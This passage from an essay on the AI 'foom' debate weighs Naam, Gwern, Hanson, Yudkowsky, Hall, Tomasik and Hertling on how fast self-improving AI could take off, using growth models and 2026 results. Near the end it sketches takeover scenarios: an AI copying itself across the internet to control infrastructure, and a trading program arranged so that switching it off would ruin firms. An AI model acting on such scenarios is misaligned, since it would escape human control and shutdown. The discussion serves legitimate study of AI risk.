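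Even a ceiling of 4 is high in human terms, because the unit is a whole team rather than a person. Gwern objected that Good and Vinge had not required intelligence to grow without limit, only that improvement stop somewhere above humanity. This is fair, but it does not address Naam's point about speed, since an AI that stops at twice its starting level has not undergone an intelligence explosion.

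### What the ceiling assumes

Naam's series levels off because it assumes that each designer works for exactly one round of fixed length and that each new design starts from nothing. If either assumption is dropped, the series no longer levels off.

Suppose first that designers may take longer. An AI that has reached 4 and works for two rounds produces a mind of 5.66. If each AI keeps working until its successor is twice as intelligent, the step from 2 to 4 takes two rounds, the step from 4 to 8 takes four, and the step from 8 to 16 takes eight. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so intelligence grows by one unit per round for as long as the work continues. Gwern argued more generally that the convergence comes from holding computation fixed. The same relationship also means that each doubling needs much more computation than the last, which does not imply a limit.

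Now suppose that rounds stay the same length but research accumulates, so that each AI builds on all the work before it. The N² rule then gives these results:

| Round | Each design starts from nothing | Research accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 5.08 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 6.80 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 8.57 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 19.7 |

A company that trains a new AI model usually repeats the whole computation, but it keeps the ideas and code from earlier models.

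The derivation below is original; neither Naam nor Gwern published it. It keeps Naam's assumption that higher intelligence costs disproportionately more, but lets research accumulate continuously. Let I be a system's ability to do research, so that a system at level I does I units of research per unit of time. Suppose that reaching level I takes I^p units of research in total. The total then grows at rate I:

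p × I^(p−1) × dI/dt = I, and therefore dI/dt = I^(2−p) / p

The exponent 2 − p determines the shape of the growth. Below, one unit of time is how long a system at level 1 would need to redo all the research that produced it.

| p | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Growth | Time from 1 to 10 | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | Explosive (infinite at time 1) | 0.68 | 0.90 |
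| 1 | 2 times | Exponential | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 times | Linear | 18 | 198 |
| 3 | 8 times | Slower than linear | about 150 | about 15,000 |

No value of p makes intelligence level off. More important for the debate, growth can be explosive even if each doubling takes more work than the last. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, but the system doing the work is twice as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.7 times as long. Naam's objection therefore works only if difficulty rises faster than the ability to deal with it. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* gives the same threshold. Doublings come at a steady pace if each takes twice as much work as the last, and growth is slower than exponential if each takes more.

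Naam's conclusion holds well enough for p = 2, the case Hoffman calculated, where rising recalcitrance cancels the extra effort and growth is only linear. It holds best for the exponential rule, in which each added unit of intelligence multiplies the total work by e (about 2.72). A system then needs about 900 units of time to go from 1 to 10 and more than 9 million to go from 10 to 20. Growth never quite stops, but it becomes too slow to notice.

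So the dispute depends on the size of p, which Naam's chemistry example does not measure. The N in his N² is the size of a molecule, and the extra difficulty of simulating a larger molecule is weak evidence of how much research it takes to double an AI's research ability. Economists have tried to measure the inverse, 1/p, which they call "returns to research", or r.

### Intel and other corporations

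Naam's second argument relied on history instead of mathematics. He wrote that corporations already have far more than human intelligence, and that many of them are working to increase it. His favorite example was Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors and better software for designing processors. The new processors then ran the new software to produce the next generation. This loop helped drive Moore's Law, the regular doubling in the power of chips, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

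A commenter on *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014), a blog post about Naam's essays, replied that Intel's collective intelligence *was* growing exponentially. The objection counts against Naam's mathematics, because under an N² rule with fixed rounds Intel's progress should have stalled, and it did not.

Intel's record can also be used to estimate p. If chips double in power every two years and the accumulated research behind them doubles every D years, then p = 2/D. For p to be 2, that research would have had to double every year, or grow about a thousandfold every decade. Chipmakers raised their spending a great deal, but nowhere near that fast. Chip design therefore looks like a field where p is well below 1 and a closed loop would explode.

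Intel's feedback loop was far from closed, because faster processors sped up simulations and design software but not the engineers' thinking. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff calculated what would happen if the researchers sped up too, and the philosopher Toby Ord retells the calculation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It assumes that AI supplies all the labor behind Moore's Law and that the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Besides the rising cost of chipmaking, Ord lists two obstacles, physical limits and the time factories need to produce a new generation of chips. Intel is better evidence that building things slows a feedback loop than that intelligence gets too hard to improve.

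Naam also argued that the first smarter-than-human AI would not take over the world, because it would not be smarter than all the people and computers that had contributed to it combined. He put these at tens or hundreds of thousands of minds, including those who had advanced metallurgy and photolithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon). This argument is stronger than the N² series because it doesn't depend on p. Under the crossover arithmetic, a machine that adds only a thousandth to the world's research effort takes many years to become its own main developer. The argument is weaker if the machine can run in many copies.

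### Gwern's reply

Gwern answered a broader claim than Naam's, that computational complexity will keep AI from ever mattering much. In his reconstruction, the argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. The best agent could therefore solve only slightly larger versions than its rivals could, which would earn it only slightly more, and these small gains would stay small over the years. Gwern thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but that each premise was questionable or false.

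He first addressed the claim that the tasks are hard. Proofs of hardness generally concern finding exact answers in the worst case. The traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible. The chemists Naam mentioned also use approximations.

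People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow barcodes on the floor. The US National Security Agency usually reads encrypted messages by planting hardware, tapping cables and stealing keys rather than by breaking the cipher. Complexity theory doesn't limit these workarounds, but a machine can use them only if it can act on the world.

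Some solvers can still be much better than others at a hard problem. Complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how fast a chip runs a program, and these can differ by several orders of magnitude. A powerful agent can also buy more computers, though how much this helps depends on the type of problem. A thousand times more computing lets an agent solve an N² problem about 32 times larger, but if each added unit doubles the work, the agent gains only about 10 units. Gwern's reply is therefore strong against Naam's N² example but weak against his exponential one.

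The premise about small rewards fails wherever agents compete, as Gwern illustrated with chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, reached a peak Elo rating of about 2882. In 2016 the best program, Komodo, was rated about 3358. The 476-point gap gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 percent per game and about a 99.8 percent chance of winning a five-game match. These figures are slightly generous, because an expected score counts a draw as half a win and the match calculation ignores draws. Komodo would still almost never lose to Carlsen, even though nobody has solved chess and both faced the same combinatorial explosion.

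A much smaller edge also adds up over a long enough contest. A player who wins 55 percent of games has a 59 percent chance of winning a five-game match and about an 84 percent chance of winning a 101-game match. Gwern thought business and careers worked like this too. His examples were an investor who gains an extra 1 percent a year and a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes in an industry where profit margins are only a few percent.

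He found the same pattern in animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly, but it is hard to argue that the mouse is 284 times smarter. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat. Returns to extra neurons had presumably been diminishing all along, yet humans still came to dominate the planet.

His last reply, that AIs can be copied, weakens Naam's series the most. A world-class Go player takes more than 15 years to train, but anyone with a second computer can copy a program that plays better. In the N² example, 100 copies that pool their work raise the ceiling from 4 to 400. This assumes that the copies do not duplicate each other's work and that there is enough hardware to run them. But the first such AI may need every computer its owners have, which is why Hertling expected even testing each round of improvements to take more than a year.

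Several of these replies do not bear on how fast a takeoff would be. An AI that always wins at chess, or that runs in a million copies, could transform society without getting any smarter. Naam agreed that the arrival of digital minds would be "a big deal" and denied only that they would quickly make themselves far more intelligent. The replies about extra computing and copying matter most to the speed of takeoff, because his argument that the gains converge assumes a fixed amount of effort in each round, and more computing or more copies would increase that effort.

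### Hard problems in 2026

Naam listed protein folding among the problems that decades of computing had failed to solve, and Gwern later pointed to AlphaFold 2. Naam was right that solving the Schrödinger equation exactly for a protein is intractable, but DeepMind's program predicts a protein's shape without doing so, because it learned from shapes that experimenters had already measured.

The history of multiplication shows why it is risky to call anything "an N² problem". In long multiplication, twice as many digits mean four times as much work. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured around 1956 that no method could do better, according to The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers*. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a student, found a method in which twice as many digits mean only three times as much work. By 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen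 had a method whose work grows at close to N log N, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

For decades most specialists believed that N log N was the limit for integer multiplication. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that goes below it. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, the mathematician David Harvey (2026) noted that people had expected most of the other results in the release to be true, but not this one. The new algorithm is faster by a small power of the logarithm. If that power were 0.01, it would save about 3 percent for a number a billion bits long, before counting any extra overhead.

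The same month brought a similar result for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and runs inside every mobile phone and MRI scanner. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform of 1965, also takes about N log N operations. OpenAI's new method was faster only in a "VERY theoretical sense", according to Cook (2026) in *Faster Fourier Transform*. On November 24 OpenAI settled how much room for improvement was left. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that in the standard model, which counts weighted sums of two numbers, the minimum is N times the square root of log N, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. For a million samples, log N is about 20 in base 2 and its square root is about 4.5, so the best possible method would be about 4.5 times faster than the standard one if the overheads were equal.

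Matrix multiplication matters more for AI, because it makes up most of the computing in a neural network. The schoolbook method takes N³ steps, so doubling the size of the matrices means eight times as much work. In 1969 Strassen reduced this to seven times. The October release brought the exponent of N down to 9/4, or about 4.8 times as much work for each doubling. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, as Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. The proof limits how much an AI could improve itself by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

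Neither the speedups nor the floors have much effect on how fast computers run today. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported the judgment that the matrix and multiplication results are not practical, and nobody had yet found a case where the matrix method is faster in practice. This supports Gwern's point about constant factors. It also weakens the arguments of both optimists and pessimists, because a theorem about very large inputs does not show how much a chip will do next year.

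Another result from that autumn bears more directly on his reply about hard problems. He had warned that many claims of hardness rest on unproved conjectures that might be false. One such conjecture is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve. Hundreds of papers rely on it. A few weeks after the October release, OpenAI published a proof that it is false, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Some problems that Naam would have called exponential may therefore be easier, at least in theory.

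But OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that this implies that for many optimization problems, it is hard to find even an approximate answer slightly better than the one given by one standard technique. So approximation, Gwern's favorite way around hard problems, has limits too, though they apply to the worst cases, which an AI may seldom meet.

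These discoveries are evidence that a model can outdo specialists at proving theorems, even though the task is as hard in the worst case as it ever was. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, whom Gwern quotes, had argued that some mathematical problems will always be too complicated for computers, so people who work on hard problems need not fear running out of work. According to Zvi, OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 problems, and the model used an average of three hours of computing for each solution it found. The October release contained 372 families of results. Harvey concluded that an automated system now solves hard research problems "far better than any human".

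### What is left of the objection

Diminishing returns are real and remain a good reason to doubt a takeoff that lasts hours. But Naam was wrong to treat them as enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, because that depends on the value of p, which complexity theory does not provide.

Chess has sometimes served as a substitute measure. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy found that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. This pattern resembles Naam's exponential rule, but the line is straight because Elo's scale is logarithmic. Also, p concerns the ability to do AI research, which neither Elo nor the odds of winning measures.

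Both sides bear the burden of proof. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect self-improving machines to become vastly more intelligent within a short time have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. The failure of Naam's series does not support those assumptions, because his premises allow linear growth just as they allow an explosion.

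### The claim that nobody had a reason to build it

Naam also thought strong AI was far off because few people were trying to build it. He gave three obstacles: nobody knew how to do it, companies had no incentive, and a sentient machine would raise ethical questions, such as whether turning it off was murder, that would slow research tremendously. He emphasized the lack of incentive most, arguing that nobody wants a self-driving car with its own opinions, which might refuse to enter certain neighborhoods or ask for a raise. In an exchange published by Gizmodo as *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, he said he fully believed smarter-than-human machines were possible, but thought they were much harder to build and much further away than enthusiasts believed.

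Hertling replied that there was plenty of incentive. Billions of dollars were already going into research, including large American and European brain projects. When he asked a conference audience who would want Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, more than half raised their hands. He also thought useful software needed something like opinions. For example, a customer service agent has to weigh pleasing the customer against controlling costs, and a self-driving car has to look for better routes. He noted that ethical problems had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs.

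Hertling was right about the financial incentive. Ord wrote that by August 2026 leading AI companies were increasingly talking about having AI do more of the work of designing and building its successor. Naam mistakenly tied general ability to sentience. He predicted "lots of demand" for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions and act on them, and he thought customers would be happy with one that only seemed sentient. That demand gave companies a reason to build systems with broad abilities, whether or not anyone wanted sentient ones.

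The mistake also affects his mathematics. His series assumes that one machine does a fixed amount of work in each round, but investors who expect to profit will pay for more computers each time. If the hardware grows tenfold with every generation and the extra copies pool their work, intelligence also ends up growing tenfold per generation, even under the N² rule. The pace then depends on how quickly the rest of the economy can supply computers.

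## The case for a gradual takeoff shared across the economy

Robin Hanson objected to foom because an AI project that buys its computers and tools from the rest of the economy has rivals who can buy the same things. He accepted that better software helps people write still better software, but asked why one small project should gain so much more from this than everyone else combined.

### Hanson's question about one small project

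In his 2014 post, Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He thought people could do so many of them because evolution had given the brain many well-honed modules, specialized parts that most tasks use in combination. Someone with slightly better modules will do better at many tasks, so people can differ in general intelligence even if no single part of the brain produces it.

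Computers also do mental tasks by combining modules. Programmers have built up libraries of modules for about seventy years, and a team that improves a module usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project and let others build on the improvement. Progress is slow because software often breaks outside the setting it came from, so much of the work is making modules that closely resemble old ones but run in slightly different conditions.

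A system that innovates better than people across a wide range of tasks would need better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far too much for a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets. A feedback loop would give the project little advantage if better software also sped up everyone else's work. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up revenue that would help it grow.

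A project that starts with a millionth of the world's capacity to innovate must double that capacity about 20 times to match the world. To do so in four weeks, it must double every 34 hours. By Hanson's figure, the world economy takes 15 years to double.

Hanson compared belief in foom to a mistake that a person in the year 1000 might make on hearing that something powerful called "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who invents an industry, forges it, and waves it about in the city square while everyone bows down. But industry took thousands of inventions, and it is spread across thousands of places and needs thousands of people to run it. Hanson thought superintelligence, like industry, was not something one project could invent.

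The analogy explains his view but is not evidence for it, because it depends on the assumption that intelligence, like industry, has no single place where an inventor could improve it. His evidence came partly from his own years in AI research, when he never saw one reasonable architecture (the overall design of a system) do hugely better than another. He also thought that most advances in software had to wait for cheaper hardware. In 2019 he added evidence from other fields in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that most innovation consists of many small improvements and a few larger ones, that the most-cited research papers collect only a small share of all citations, and that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly. He said that he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that transformed a system's performance, or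 evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains.

In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The mathematical results of 2026 make that forecast very hard to defend. They show that he overestimated how much work remained, but that work could still have been done in small steps.

Hanson made an exception for emulated brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so the last improvement could release most of its value at once. A scan would also copy a person's modules, moving intelligence from people to machines without anyone having to create it. Hanson still did not expect one team to get far ahead. In the 2008 posts that he and Yudkowsky later collected, he argued that information about progress would leak between teams and limit their leads. He attributed humans' vast lead over other animals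 to how hard it is for innovations to leak between species.

Hanson thought another sudden jump in growth was more likely than a steady acceleration. In his reading of history, growth had accelerated mainly in three such jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. But the gains from farming and industry had spread much more widely than those from the arrival of humans, so he expected the next jump to be worldwide too. According to a summary in the book, he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

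### Why an AI might do better to trade

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall had reached a similar conclusion by asking how an AI could best improve itself. In his 2009 essay *Singularity, part 3*, published by the Foresight Institute, he estimated that about 30,000 Americans worked in fields related to cognitive science, and supposed that together they improved AI as fast as Moore's Law improved chips. On those assumptions, one human-level AI working alone would improve itself by about 0.002 percent a year. Hall concluded that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year.

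Hall argued that if the AI planned to trade until it was large enough to go it alone, the point at which going alone became worthwhile would keep moving away. Once AI can do a researcher's job cheaply, the number of AI researchers in the whole economy will multiply, and the products on sale will improve faster too. An AI may get better at building chips, but so will Intel. Hall claimed that any AI that tried to improve alone would fall steadily further behind the market, even if it spent all its effort on itself and 300 researchers could do the work of his 30,000.

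This argument assumes much of its conclusion. Intel keeps pace with the AI only if Intel has AI of similar quality at about the same time. If only one project has a machine that can do research, researchers elsewhere in the economy do not multiply, and the project may catch up with them. Hall also compared the market with a single machine, but by his own figures 30,000 copies would equal the whole field. Two years earlier, in *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) had argued that the scientific community can learn without apparent limit, even if no individual can, and that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates such a community. A single project could therefore contain much of the specialization and exchange that he thought an AI would have to find in the market.

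In 2009 Hall worked out what 30,000 copies could achieve. He imagined the researchers resigning and spending their salaries on servers for the machines that replaced them. If hardware and software each improved at the pace of Moore's Law, the machines would do the work of about 5 billion people after a decade. He called this an upper bound and expected bottlenecks to prevent it. In this scenario the machines' total output would double about every seven months, so even this argument against an overnight takeoff is consistent with what Bostrom called a moderate one.

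Hall also had a test for how easily an AI could rewrite its own code. If automatic programming were easy, he wrote, human programmers would already have assistants that drastically improved their work. They did not in 2009, but they did by 2026, so he would no longer have this evidence that programming is hard to automate. Companies use these assistants themselves and also sell them to their competitors' programmers, which fits his picture of a market in tools.

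### Tomasik's six replies to Bostrom

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik answered six arguments drawn from Bostrom's chapter. He described himself as playing devil's advocate for a soft takeoff and acknowledged that Bostrom might be right.

Bostrom had suggested that one missing insight might hold back a system that was otherwise nearly complete. Tomasik knew of little precedent for this. Neural networks arrived in stages over decades, and even the most important advances in machine learning cut error rates by perhaps half, far less than a hard takeoff would require. Outside AI, he thought nuclear weapons were the nearest example of a single step that transformed a country's position. He also rejected Bostrom's idea that a system's progress might go unnoticed until it passed some threshold, because developers measure performance constantly.

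Tomasik's reply about reading is stronger. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old and then absorbs a whole library in weeks. Tomasik pointed out that developers would first have a machine that read as well as a six-year-old, and before that a cruder one that worked on simplified text. Each would already have gone through the internet, because companies use a system as soon as it offers even a modest advantage. Language models have since developed much as he described.

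Tomasik agreed that funding could multiply by a factor of 10, or perhaps 50 in a Cold War–style arms race. A fiftyfold increase would give a project 50 human-level AIs instead of one, which he did not think was obviously important. He also expected the money to come well before AI reached human level, since companies and armies would be unlikely to ignore a machine with almost human intelligence. He gave much the same answer to Bostrom's suggestion that more researchers would join. Newcomers would need years of experience to produce new ideas, and the number of people working on safety and policy would grow too.

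Elsewhere in the essay, Tomasik guessed that 10 to 50 times more funding could speed up AI research at least tenfold. That would cut Bostrom's 18-month doubling time to less than two months, a significant speedup. So Tomasik's reply depends on the money arriving early, when it would speed progress toward human-level AI and leave less room for funding to grow during the takeoff. But early money would also strengthen Bostrom's case, because it would pay for many computers that could then run copies of the first human-level system.

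Bostrom's fifth argument was that growth becomes exponential once a system does most of the work of improving itself. Tomasik replied that the world economy and the chip industry also use their own output to grow, and neither has exploded. He also questioned why self-improvement should be especially fast, since people now improve machines far less intelligent than themselves, which is usually easier than improving something as smart as oneself. He compared AI to a company that can copy the market leader's designs while it catches up. A machine at human level would lose that advantage.

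An exponential curve can also take a long time to overtake a straight line. Suppose human engineers add one unit of intelligence a year to a system that starts at 1, while an identical system improves itself at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. The self-improving system stays behind for about 36 years. In practice both kinds of work would go into the same system, but the example shows that self-improvement can begin without a visible jump.

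Tomasik thought the best case for a takeoff that looks rapid to people was that digital minds are fast and easy to copy. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers. He expected there to be many more human developers than that by then, but with enough hardware the AI could copy itself until its total thinking time far exceeded theirs. He noted Hanson's argument that this might be a one-time boost, not a permanently higher growth rate, but even a one-time boost could radically change the balance of power between people and machines. He thought slightly weaker AIs might help people keep up, and any wealthy group close to the frontier could use the same advantages.

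Bostrom's sixth argument answers Hanson most directly. The outside world may have far more research capability than any one project, but most of that capability is not focused on the project's system. Tomasik replied that IBM's Watson took 15 people about four years, using tools that millions of others had made. The leap to a machine that could take over the world would be far larger, and he thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how many more people it would take. Bostrom's point does weaken Hanson's comparison, because a project has to improve its AI faster than others improve theirs, not out-innovate farmers, drug companies and car makers at their own work. The others working on AI are a small part of the world economy.

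### How weak the first feedback would be

In Katja Grace's Google example, from *Superintelligence 6*, staff spend 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, so a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them only 0.05 percent. Grace expected the feedback between better products and more productive staff to build up slowly, but it will never build up if staff keep spending the same share of their time on searches. Even a search engine that answered instantly would save only 0.5 percent, and no later improvement could add to that. Feedback becomes strong only when a company's products take over more of its employees' work.

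Yudkowsky had drawn the same distinction in 2008, in a post included in his book with Hanson. He described a man who buys a single bond, spends the interest and believes he has discovered compound growth. To create a loop, the man would have to reinvest his earnings again and again, and if he reinvested only 0.1 percent of them, the effect would take a long time to notice.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen if someone gave Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, without the knowledge behind them. He guessed that the next generation of chips might take 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, computers 64 times faster would make them work 64 times faster. He considered this second case unrealistic but useful, because it shows how different a closed loop is from a company that merely uses its own products.

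Grace and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that feedback is weak while machines do a small part of the work. They disagreed over whether one project could close the feedback loop before its competitors. Hanson also objected that it is easy to invent a model in which growth explodes. He imagined a company that studies many models of future demand, finds that in nearly all of them sales either stagnate or soar, and claims that even a 0.1 percent chance of soaring justifies the investment. Investors should be skeptical, he wrote, because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Yudkowsky replied that most AI designs would fail to take off, but that some companies do achieve such growth, so no universal law forbids it.

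### Hertling's twenty years

Hertling gave a timeline for a soft takeoff. He supposed that the first human-level AI would need 10,000 computers and that computing power would double every 18 months. The same AI would need about 100 computers ten years later and a single computer ten years after that. Alternatively, one AI could keep all the hardware and run up to 10,000 times faster. He cited chess as a precedent, since there are perhaps hundreds or a few thousand very strong human players, but millions of computers can run the best chess software.

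The first AI would improve slowly because it must test each idea. It needs all 10,000 computers for itself, so it cannot run the tests side by side. If it tries 1,000 ideas, and each takes 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour to check that nothing else has become worse, one round takes 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years.

This limit soon disappears on Hertling's own assumptions. After ten years the same number of computers can run 100 copies, which finish a round in five days. After twenty they can run 10,000 copies and finish in a little over an hour. A more advanced AI might need more computing for each test, but nothing in the calculation implies that a takeoff that starts slowly will stay slow. Hall, assuming a faster doubling time than Hertling's, had predicted a thousandfold speedup in ten years, enough for a human-level AI to read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's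 intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

Today's AI systems give another reason to think Hertling's twenty years is too long. Developers need enormous clusters of chips to train a leading language model, but each copy runs on a tiny fraction of them. When training ends, a developer can use the cluster to run many copies at once, without waiting for chips to get cheaper.

Hertling called the result a singularity even without an intelligence explosion. Within twenty years of the first such AI, he expected a whole civilization of them, all thinking faster than the people they share the planet with. He thought their speed, numbers and different motivations would together make the future unknowable and probably put it out of human control. He objected to Naam's confidence that this was far off, because people who believe it is far off will do less to study the risks.

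### How defenders of a fast takeoff answer

One answer to Hanson is that a project can keep its methods secret. Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that companies commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He added that the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Nazi Germany more successfully than from the Soviet Union, with which many of its scientists sympathized. He described a government that scans only loyal and highly skilled people, tests the resulting emulations, and runs millions of copies that share its aims. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets were impossible, only that people leak far more to each other than they did to chimpanzees. He also expected projects to choose people for their earning power, and doubted that copies of the same person would stay united. A few months of secrecy might decide the outcome of a takeoff that lasts weeks, but matters little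 in one that lasts ten years.

Defenders of a fast takeoff also argue that AI may lack only one final component, which in Bostrom's version is a key insight that arrives after everything else is ready. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* objected that this could be true of any project but seems to happen rarely on a large scale. The participant also pointed out that Bostrom's two other arguments about algorithms show only how people might mistake an easy problem for a hard one.

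The Google example suggests a better version. Suppose AI does part of a research project's work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90 percent it goes 10 times as fast, and at 99 percent 100 times, so automating the last few tasks adds the most speed. This makes a late surge plausible even if AI improves steadily. For the surge to stay within one project, competitors who have automated 90 percent of their work must also be unable to find or buy the means to automate the rest.

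In one of his replies to Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would have great difficulty trading what they had learned. Even two copies of one program that saw an apple for the first time would each form their own concept of it, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". AIs with different designs would find it harder still to exchange improvements to their code. Each could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to the others, so the gains from self-improvement would stay with the AI that made them. He also doubted that an economy of specialized AIs could match people. Human skill in biology research, for example, depends on a whole mind, and he compared an AI with only that skill to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

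Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in earlier technologies. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate's predictions after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model, judged him clearly right about this. Most leading systems now use the same design, the transformer, so one improvement can help with language, speech and images. Two commenters disagreed. One thought it nearly impossible at present for two language models to exchange what they have learned internally, and the other thought developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Hanson and these critics can both be right, because researchers can share methods even if their models cannot exchange what they have learned. But developers may still keep a method secret even if others could use it.

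In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his own side. The program learned Go without studying any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky thought Hanson had treated accumulated human knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains, and here a simpler program played better without centuries of it. Hanson thought this was weak evidence because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly. Go also lets a program generate its own practice games, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The more general systems that followed, such as GPT-4, learned from a large share of everything people have written, as Hanson's view would suggest.

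The scorecard also favors Hanson on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a person could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. Leading AI projects have instead needed vast amounts of hardware and money. A commenter divided the credit more evenly, favoring Yudkowsky on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson on computing and on large projects that sell their output.

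The arrival of these giant projects refutes the picture of a small machine in a basement, but it also weakens Hanson's argument, which was against a takeover by a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. A project that starts with 1 percent of the world's capacity to innovate needs fewer than 7 doublings to match the world, compared with 20 for one that starts with a millionth.

### A shared takeoff can still leave people behind

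Yudkowsky also argued that even if Hanson were right about nearly everything, with many AIs trading improvements freely and none taking off alone, people could still lose because they cannot install the improvements. Even an emulated human brain would be hard to upgrade, since nobody designed it for that, and a living brain would keep working at its old speed. He compared people in such an economy to a country where no one can invest or adopt new technology.

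This matters for Hall's argument because an AI could gain from trade without trading with people. Economists have long held that a weak producer can still gain by specializing in whatever it does least badly. Yudkowsky pointed out that this argument assumes training, supervising and checking the worker cost less than the work is worth. He doubted that a mind thinking thousands of times faster than a person would spend what felt like a year explaining a problem to a human to get a slow and probably wrong answer.

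Tomasik thought an AI could take over without an intelligence explosion. A human-level AI that could copy itself across the internet might gain control of vital infrastructure, and one good way to spread would be to become a useful product that many people wanted to install. He found such scenarios more plausible than one in which a machine rapidly makes itself superintelligent. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined a narrower case, in which a trading program arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin powerful financial firms.

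According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson put the chance of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 99 percent, though commenters noted that the two seem to count different outcomes as doom. Some people find a shared takeoff reassuring partly because they expect coalitions of slightly weaker projects to hold back the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that one project could dominate anyway, but he later added a note that the argument contained a big mistake.

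Tomasik doubted for a different reason that a balance of power would last. He expected several AIs of similar ability to hold each other in check for a time, while people handed control to machines or emulations that could keep up. He thought a single power was plausible in the long run, because a computer, unlike a king, can reprogram its servants to want to obey and so is unlikely to lose control through rebellion.

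## How technologists and computer scientists answered

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about takeoff since 2008. In the autumn of 2014, publicity about Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's book drew in many people from outside their circle, most of whom thought the alarm was misplaced. Some objected that a superintelligent machine would have no wish to harm anyone, and others that human-level AI was centuries away. Neither objection addresses how long a takeoff would last, since a machine without malice, or one first built in 2300, could still improve enormously within days. A few critics did address speed, and of their points, Kevin Kelly's and Ernest Davis's have lasted best.

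### Lanier's talk on Edge

Edge.org, an online magazine that the literary agent John Brockman edits, published a talk by Jaron Lanier on November 14, 2014. Lanier had visited Brockman the weekend before, with news reports about Musk and Hawking on his mind, and had talked for an hour. Brockman invited his contributors to reply in up to 500 words. Edge lists 18 people who did, including Kelly, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nathan Myhrvold and Stuart Russell.

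Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, argued that the people who welcome a machine takeover and the people who dread it believe the same myth. He objected to the story that AI algorithms are leading to a new form of life that will surpass and rule people. He did not object to the algorithms themselves, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition work.

Lanier's main example was machine translation. For three decades researchers had looked for a compact algorithm that could translate with little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere got usable results by matching phrases in a new document against a huge stock of human translations. Slang and current events keep changing, so translation services have to collect new examples from millions of human translators every day. He complained that companies pay these people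 nothing and present the result as a freestanding mind. He compared the arrangement to a religion in which people build pyramids for a god and an elite benefits.

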